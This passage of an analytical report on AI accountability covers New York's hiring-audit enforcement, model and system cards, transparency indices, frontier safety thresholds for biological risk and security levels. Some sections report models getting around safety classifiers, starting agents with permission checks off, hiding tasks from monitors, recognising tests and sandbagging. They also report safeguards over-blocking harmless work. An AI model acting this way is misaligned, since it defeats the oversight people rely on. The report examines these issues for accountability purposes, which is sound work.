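The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that on one occasion an operator told the caller to send the complaint to the employer. The department had received only two complaints about these tools, according to Hoodline (2026).

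The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department therefore checked only companies that had already published an audit, and it missed most of the possible defects even among those.

Sources disagree about whether the law let the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it did not. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report the Comptroller's finding that the law did allow such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them. The Comptroller is probably right, because the department defended its reliance on complaints by citing a lack of resources. The department also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to find any with two complaints and a phone line that lost three out of four test calls.

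The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The department has since gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing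 laws. A city bill from May 2026 would give the department an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Which link failed

Several parts of the process were weak, but scope failed first. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool and does not have to disclose its decision, so nobody knows how many audits there should be. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would spare researchers hundreds of hours of searching, but it would not reveal which employers should have filed an audit and didn't.

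A more active department could use the commissioner's subpoena power, which WilmerHale notes, to demand records and test an employer's claim that its managers don't rely mainly on the software. Investigators would still need a reason to pick one company that has disclosed nothing over another. One remedy would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a scoring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. That would give investigators a statement they could prove false, which they don't have when an employer says nothing. Fisher Phillips also describes state bills that would close the loophole and let applicants sue both employers and the tools' developers.

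Even if every employer had complied, the ratios would have meant little because most applicants' race was unknown. Enforcement was also poor, but a better complaint line would have done little for applicants who could not tell whether the law covered the tool that rejected them.

### Chatbots

This kind of test works for a general-purpose chatbot only some of the time. If a recruiter asks one to rank 50 CVs, an auditor can calculate impact ratios from the rankings, as for any other hiring tool. But when the same chatbot advises someone on what salary to ask for, it selects nobody, so there is no selection rate to compare.

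The tester has to construct a comparison instead. One way is to send the same request for salary advice many times, changing only the name of the person asking, and compare the average salaries the chatbot suggests for men's and women's names. The result may not hold for letters of reference, where the tester would have to compare something harder to measure, such as how warmly the chatbot praises each candidate. The tester also has to decide beforehand which requests call for the same answer, because a man and a woman who ask about their risk of breast cancer should get different advice.

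## Turning transparency into documents that can be checked

Some of the disagreement Jobin and colleagues found over transparency goes away once somebody specifies who a disclosure is for, because a customer, a company and a regulator need different facts about the same AI system.

### Four kinds of reader

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, using a general-purpose model rented from a developer. Before customers act on the chatbot's advice, they need to know that a machine is answering. The notice has to appear in the conversation rather than in the terms of service, preferably with a way to reach a pharmacist.

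The pharmacy is the deployer, the organisation that puts someone else's model to use. It has to decide whether the model is good enough for questions about drug interactions. To decide, it needs the exact version of the model, the tasks and languages on which the developer tested it, the error rates, the uses the developer advises against, and notice before the model changes. A general warning that the model "may make mistakes" doesn't help the pharmacy choose, because it is true of every model.

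A regulator needs enough detail to dispute the developer's conclusions, including where the training data came from, how each test worked, who ran it and which results were bad. The developer can supply much of this in confidence. The public needs a plain-language account of known risks and serious incidents. The account should give dates, so that people can see whether the developer knew about a problem before it hurt anyone.

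An auditor can check the first disclosure by opening the chatbot and looking for the notice. The other three depend on documents.

### Model cards

In 2019, researchers at Google proposed the model card, a standard form for developers to describe a model to its users. Its sections include "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, adopted the form, which became the usual way to document models there.

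In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) first listed what model cards should contain so they could identify what the cards leave out. They found 83 suitable papers on ethical requirements for AI, drew 25 at random (including the survey by Jobin and colleagues), and added the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI. They also read three documentation frameworks, including the original model card proposal. Over three rounds of sorting, they identified 43 requirements and grouped them under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. A typical requirement is that developers explain how they look for bias in a model's output.

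They then compared the list with three earlier studies of model cards and with ten actual cards. Five were cards the earlier studies had praised, and five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards together covered 11. Twenty-eight requirements appeared in none of the ten.

All ten cards gave some information about the quality of the data, training or results, and almost all described intended uses. None explained how a user could interpret the model's predictions, how a person could override them, or what trade-offs the developer had made, such as between accuracy and fairness. Only one reported on an audit. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat the cards partly as marketing, which would explain why capabilities get so much more space than risks.

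Ten cards are a small sample, but half of them came from a pool of good examples, so ordinary cards may well be worse. A bigger problem is that the list came from guidelines for whole AI systems, and some of its items are not really up to the model's developer. One item is an explanation of how users learn that they are dealing with an AI, but in the pharmacy example, only the pharmacy can ensure that they do.

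Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose policy committee includes people from Microsoft, Google, the OECD and civil society groups, addresses this division of labour in *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*. It observes that developers document their models without knowing what deployers need, and that deployers then struggle to explain the system to users. It proposes that the industry agree on which documents each layer of the supply chain should produce, from computing and cloud services to the model and its deployment, with extra requirements for settings such as medical diagnosis. Templates would vary with the type of system and its risks, and would cover failures in real use as well as test results.

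Under such a scheme, the developer might give the pharmacy the chatbot's error rates on medical questions in each language. The pharmacy would add its own tests on drug interactions and write the notice for customers. If the chatbot then gave dangerous advice in Polish, an auditor could find out whether the developer had never tested Polish or the pharmacy had ignored the result. Partnership on AI has not yet specified what goes in each document, and the developer and the pharmacy are likely to disagree about this. Partnership on AI also suggests strengthening one or two existing reporting schemes, such as the G7's Hiroshima Process, instead of starting another.

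### System cards and training data

Frontier model developers now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and mostly report tests run before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, false statements, deception of users and dangerous capabilities. It also includes evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety lab. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a change log and a section on how the company uses the model internally.

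The cards contain far less about training data. The GPT-6 Astra card has about a page on data and training, but nearly 30 pages on how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour. Anthropic's cards have a similar imbalance. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the company's June 2026 models, lists their training data, training methods, number of parameters and architecture as undisclosed.

A useful summary of training data would let people find out whether a developer had used their work, and let testers find out whether the data included their test questions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask developers for the details this requires: the five largest sources of each kind of data (such as public datasets, licensed material, data from the company's own users and text generated by other models), the total size, the mix of languages, and the name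 of any web crawler and how to opt out of it.

Developers can also publish a model's weights without disclosing enough about its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that disclosed more, releasing its model's weights, data and training code. The European Union and California now legally require some disclosures.

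### Who could check a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how much an outsider can verify. The two names refer to one model. Anthropic offers it to everyone as Fable, with safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser safeguards.

| Statement by Anthropic | Who could check it | What the check would take |
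|---|---|---|
| Its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows websites' instructions about what it may collect | Outsiders, in part | A website's own access logs |
| The model sets records on several third-party benchmarks | Outsiders, in part | Running the public tests on Fable |
| The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 | Outsiders, roughly | Questions about events before and after that date |
| Tests by METR, an outside evaluator, fit Anthropic's finding of low risk from automated AI research | METR | METR's own results |
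| The training data included private datasets and synthetic data | Only Anthropic | The training records |
| Certain kinds of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Only Anthropic | Logs of internal use |
| A version trained only to be helpful scored in the range for a harmful-manipulation threshold | Only Anthropic | A version that the public cannot use |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Nobody | A way to measure a risk that has not materialised |
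| The model has a mildly positive view of its circumstances | Nobody | A way to tell whether its reports about itself are accurate |

Even the checks that outsiders can run have limits. A website's owner can see whether visits labelled "ClaudeBot" obey the rules, but can't rule out visits from an unlabelled crawler. Someone who reruns a benchmark may get the same score and still not know whether the model was trained on the questions.

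The 0.01% figure is one of the more useful numbers in the card because it concerns how the model behaved in use. The misbehaviour included getting around safety classifiers and starting other agents with permission checks turned off. That rate means fewer than 100 cases in every million monitored completions. To judge the figure, an outsider would need to know how many completions Anthropic monitored and what its monitoring could detect. Only Anthropic has access to the logs today, but it could give them to an auditor. It already lets outside evaluators test versions of its models, although it ran most of the tests in this card itself.

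Access would not help much with the last two rows. Anthropic cited recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low" from "very low". An auditor could confirm that those incidents happened and that the company followed its own process, but not that "low" is correct. The model's responses often include the caveat that it may describe its circumstances positively only because of its training.

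Anthropic also reports that its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. It can confirm this result from its own records, but nobody can confirm that no such deception occurred. The same card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, so a clean monitoring result is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both findings, since a reader with only the first would have been too confident.

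### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' Index compares the major developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. The third and latest edition scored 13 companies in December 2025 on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 the model and its release; and 36 how people use it and what happens as a result.

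The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, the two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle.

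At least part of the fall from 58 came from companies disclosing less. Six companies that had also taken part in 2024 scored lower, with drops ranging from two points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, and some stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The fall may also partly reflect changes in method, since Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

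Companies were most secretive about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models. They usually published the results of safety and capability tests, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes Partnership on AI's review of more than 150 documents to see how 13 providers report on usage, incidents and effects on society after release.

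The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the Index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six whose reports the researchers compiled. The results are also ageing. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are now several generations old. The indicators concern disclosure, so a company can earn a point for a figure that no outsider can confirm. A high score therefore suggests that an auditor would have more to work with, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

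### Objections to disclosure

Developers have reasons to withhold some information. For example, a list of requests that get past a model's biology safeguards would help someone trying to make a weapon. The usual solution is to give different readers different versions, as Anthropic does by publishing redacted copies of its risk reports. Similarly, when describing how it protects model weights from theft, a developer could disclose that two people must approve every copy without naming them. But the public can't tell whether a passage was redacted because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, so someone independent has to read the full version.

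Trade secrets are harder to assess. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, and IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, and rivals may gain more from learning the training methods of a company that is. Customers may also influence how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other resources. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mostly to how much each one values transparency, not to pressure across the industry. The business suppliers' higher scores suggest a simpler explanation, that corporate buyers ask for these details before they sign.

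Long documents can also overwhelm their readers. The Fable 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages, and even enthusiasts no longer read everything closely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next card in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that after so many cards it made sense to focus on what was new. An earlier review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also passed quickly over whatever had not changed much. This is sensible, but if a developer copies an error from one card to the next, it could go unnoticed for a long time.

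Anthropic's four-page summary helps, as do change logs. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest a standard machine-readable structure, which would let a deployer pull out the few facts it needs. AI can also do some of the searching. Wan and colleagues found more company disclosures by using AI agents, but they still reviewed every item by hand.

Published statements can still be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this because it had also trained the model on the public test questions. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 needed corrections within two days, including to charts that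 carried the wrong model's name.

A careful reader might have noticed the wrong name on a chart. The mistake about the training questions was much harder to catch from outside, and it mattered more, because a model trained on a test's questions can score well without being any better at the task. An auditor with access to the training records could have caught it before publication.

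## Turning safety and security into thresholds and safeguards

Developers run many of the tests they report in system cards because of their safety frameworks. Most frameworks follow roughly the same procedure. The developer names a severe risk, sets a capability threshold for it, tests the model and compares the results with the threshold. Someone with the authority then chooses the safeguards, or holds the model back, and records the reasons.

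New York's bias audits count decisions that employers have already made, but a safety framework has to work before harm occurs, because the harms are too large to wait for. The developer therefore tests what a model could help someone do, and has to infer from those tests how dangerous it would be in real use.

### The Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The idea spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in May 2024 at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from four regions, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East and Samsung from Asia. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)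 records that other companies had joined by February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured severe risks, when it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep its models' risks below that threshold. According to the UK government's announcement, a company that could not keep risks below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

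It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices. A company can evidently be very open about how it built a model without saying what would make it stop. IBM had the highest score in that month's Foundation Model Transparency Index, but it had only summarised its existing governance, without a framework for severe risks.

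The promise to hold back is much harder to check, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed, according to the UK government, to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, but companies still set their own.

### Two thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

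In its system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported three automated tests for the lower threshold. For each test, it gave a score above which it would consider the result notable or a cause for concern.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Result for Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
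| Designing DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |

Mythos 5.1 passed the virology marks, one only narrowly. It fell far short on the DNA test, but Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The company concluded that the model might have reached CB-1, said it was difficult to be fully confident, and treated it as though it had.

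That was a sensible way to handle the doubt. If Anthropic is wrong, some biologists will have harmless requests blocked, but the opposite mistake could contribute to mass deaths. The decision also makes auditing easier, because an auditor can check that the safeguards are on without settling the scientific question. Later that month, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

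The evidence on CB-2 depends more on human judgement. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and weapons defence worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No one gave the model a 4, and the biologists' median score was 2, meaning its help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

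Anthropic also took part in an exercise with a beneficial task. Five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

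This result seems to suggest that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but Anthropic decided it had not. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic's decision is defensible, since the specialists in the exercise were not world-leading and protecting a crop is different from making a weapon. But five teams is a very small sample, and the exercise did not really test the threshold, which compares the model with one of the world's best experts.

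### What score would have crossed the line

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz, who quotes the biology results from the model's system card, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher numbers would have changed it.

In the latest exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said the task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. However, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

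Anthropic could have decided in advance that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold. A 3 would then have been clearly below it, and readers could have tracked how close later models came. Without such a number, the company can give the same answer for every model, as long as each is only modestly better than the last. Mowshowitz calls these assessments "a function of vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions.

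He also doubts that the method would reveal a step change in advance. The tests show what a particular group could do with the model in a limited time. Anthropic's case against CB-2 rests on the model's weaknesses, and somebody may later find a way around them, perhaps by having other software check its calculations. The model would then become more dangerous without a new release to trigger a test. Anthropic can reduce this risk by retesting old models with new methods, but it would still have to think of each method before an attacker did.

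People can still disagree about whether a numerical threshold has been met. One of Anthropic's criteria for AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate from November that AI was accelerating research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. He thought Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing that threshold. The framework also needs a rule for estimates this uncertain and this close to the threshold. Anthropic already has one in practice for CB-1, where it treats a model that may have reached the threshold as having done so.

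### Safeguards after release

For a model at CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controls who can get an exemption, pays people to report ways around the classifiers, prepares to respond quickly to new workarounds, and protects the model's weights from theft. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic sent risky queries to a weaker model instead, and this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

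These safeguards change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. The change may well have been an improvement, but it left the June system card's description of the safeguards out of date.

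SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, has begun to track such changes. The 542 prompts in its BioTIER test range from ordinary biology, which it thinks should be open to everyone, to topics it thinks developers should restrict. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most results barely changed, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. The test also measures how many hazardous prompts a model refuses, so an auditor could use it to check whether a developer had made a model more useful but less safe.

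Developers also have to find out whether determined users can get past the classifiers. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past them as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal is much easier to audit than a promise of "robust" safeguards because it had a date, a comparison and a promised report. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and it had set the goal partly because future attackers might be more sophisticated than any its existing methods could simulate.

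In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The CB-1 threshold, however, concerns people with only basic training. A developer that tests only how much a model helps beginners could therefore overlook scientists, who are among the people most able to use its help.

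### Holding a model back

A developer can also delay a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to work on security and on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human values and intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest start for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

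Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest frontier model shows that a leading developer can slow down voluntarily, even less than two weeks after going public. But Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, and he did not attribute it to crossing a threshold. He could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders can check that six weeks have passed, but they have no published test for judging whether that progress is satisfactory.

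In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He also proposed a law that would take part of the decision away from companies like his own by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

### Security levels

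Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards such as classifiers. No company can make theft impossible, so a requirement to protect the model must specify which attackers the company should be able to stop. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels, each defined by a class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
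|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups |
| 5 | Those groups' highest-priority operations |

A developer can then match the level to the danger. It might accept level 2 for a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, and require level 4 before training one that could help design a new pathogen. The levels also help an auditor judge controls. Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, as in the earlier example, could stop one dishonest employee but would do little against a state agency that had secretly taken over the server enforcing the rule.

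These controls get harder to test as the attackers become more capable. A company can hire a few professional hackers for a month to imitate a criminal group, but it can't hire a foreign intelligence service to test its defenses. At the top security levels, an auditor therefore has to rely more on the system's design, such as how many machines hold the weights and how they connect to the internet, than on staged attacks.

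Baselines for AI security are broader and less demanding. The British government published a code of practice with 13 principles in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical standard on it. The principles cover the whole life of an AI system. An organisation should assess the threats to its system, keep track of its models and data, control access to them, check its suppliers, test before release, install security updates, monitor how the system behaves, and dispose of old data and models safely. These steps are worthwhile for a bank's chatbot as well as a frontier model, but a developer could follow all of them and still be unable to keep out a determined state attacker.

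### Grading the frameworks

Researchers have also compared the frameworks with good practice in risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria grouped under four dimensions. They looked at how a developer would identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and at what it had committed to do. They published the reasoning behind each of the 780 grades, with quotations and suggested improvements.

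Anthropic's framework scored 34%. A low score on this scale shows that an outsider could hold the company to very little, but not that its models are dangerous, since a developer may take precautions that it has not written down. The grades date from 2025, and Anthropic and others have since rewritten their frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers some of those later versions. It credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but concludes that they have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, praises Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urges the company to reverse changes it made in version 3.0.

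Both assessments cover written commitments more than what happens at release. METR's pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 was closer to the actual release decision, but METR (2026) did not aim to verify that Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds.

### Developers can change the rules

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. One of them changed the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold had concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but the new wording requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist.

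Anthropic called this a clarification. It may have been one, but replacing a team's best expert sounds much harder than helping the team, and the new wording took effect in May, shortly before the company released Mythos 5. Anthropic could show whether the change affected that release by publishing its judgement of Mythos 5 under both versions.

Competition could also weaken the rules. Some frameworks that companies published around the Seoul deadline contained disclaimers that would let them relax their safeguards if rivals were less careful. A company might reasonably argue that holding back achieves little when an equally dangerous model is already available. But if several companies reserve this right, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for all.

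### How much risk is acceptable

A precise capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Anthropic judges that its measures make the catastrophic risk from CB-1 models "low, but still not negligible", but doesn't say how low that is or how low it would have to be. A developer could instead set a limit, such as a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. People could then debate whether the limit was too high, and an auditor could examine the calculation behind the developer's risk estimate.

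The calculation might be mostly guesswork. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that there is little historical evidence on many AI risks, so nobody can estimate their likelihood and severity with confidence. They describe a guide that recommends making society more resilient instead of relying only on predictions. This is good advice for governments, which can prepare hospitals for an epidemic whatever its cause. But a developer still has to decide whether to release its model, and a rough estimate with stated assumptions would be easier for critics to assess than a risk rating of "low".

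### Models that recognise a test

Tests may also give the wrong answer because the model can tell it is being tested. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't say so. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear below a threshold it has reached.

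Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. For several of the biology tests, the company also used a version trained without the usual refusals, so that they would not hide what the model could do. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic thought this too rare to affect its conclusions. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) says its work on misalignment is limited partly because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and because their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

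Scores can also be too high. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that tests often fail to predict real-world performance, sometimes because the results are inflated or the test conditions are too artificial. A threshold based on a single score is therefore unreliable, since the score may be too high or too low, and this is a good reason to combine automated tests with exercises involving people.

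### The case for flexible rules

Developers reply that fixed rules would lock in immature tests. Anthropic says that risk governance in such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and its own biology tests support the point. If a 2024 law had made the DNA screening test compulsory, developers might still be relying on a score that Anthropic no longer trusts. Passing the mark for the virology questions with images also no longer helps to distinguish one new model from another, because Mythos 5.1 and several earlier models scored more than twice the experts' average.

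This is a strong argument against fixing the tests permanently, but a weaker one for letting a developer change a threshold whenever it likes. A framework could allow new tests but require the developer to choose them before seeing a model's results, run the old and new versions side by side once, and explain any difference. Anthropic already does part of this. It publishes each version of its policy with the date and the changes marked, and it reported the DNA test one more time before dropping it. When it updated the virology questions, it published two earlier models' scores on both versions. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version and lower on the new one. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and readers could use the published scores to judge for themselves.

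## Assigning the work inside an organisation

Most organisations that use AI did not build the model. A bank that buys a chatbot can't retrain it, and the developer's tests for biological weapons won't show whether one customer can see another's balance. But the bank decides which records the chatbot can read, who monitors it and when to turn it off. A principle such as "customer data should be secure" will change very little unless the bank gives each of those decisions to a particular person.

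Two of the best-known guides to dividing up this work are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

### The NIST framework and its Playbook

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers who is responsible for AI risks, what training staff receive, and how the organisation keeps track of its AI systems and deals with suppliers.

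The other functions can apply to a single system. To map a system, the organisation records the system's purpose, who will use it, what could go wrong and which parts come from outside, then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. To measure, it tests for qualities such as security, privacy and fairness before release and during use, and records any risk it can't measure. To manage, it ranks the risks, decides how to respond to each, and prepares to handle incidents and switch the system off.

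Many of the outcomes are too general to audit. One is that staff should understand the system's requirements, and NIST's example of a requirement is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". Two auditors could disagree about whether a given chatbot meets that requirement, so it is still a principle.

The companion Playbook gives an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading for each outcome in the framework. For instance, the framework says only that an organisation should have the means to keep an inventory of its AI systems. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook's chapter on the first function, suggests making a particular person or team responsible for the inventory and recording each system's documentation, incident plan and contacts. An auditor could pick a system from the inventory and call the contact to check whether they know about it.

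The Playbook is voluntary, and NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". An organisation can adopt as few of the suggestions as it likes, so a claim to follow the framework means little until the organisation lists the outcomes it has adopted. EPIC, an American privacy group, aimed to distil the suggestions into its own "more actionable instructions". NIST planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but the latest entry in the *Playbook Audit Log* (2023) dates from August 2023. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

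Companies can make good use of NIST's framework. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) describes how Workday, a business software company, matched its existing controls to the framework's categories and wrote a questionnaire for assessing other companies' AI tools. A board that included senior executives decided the difficult cases.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

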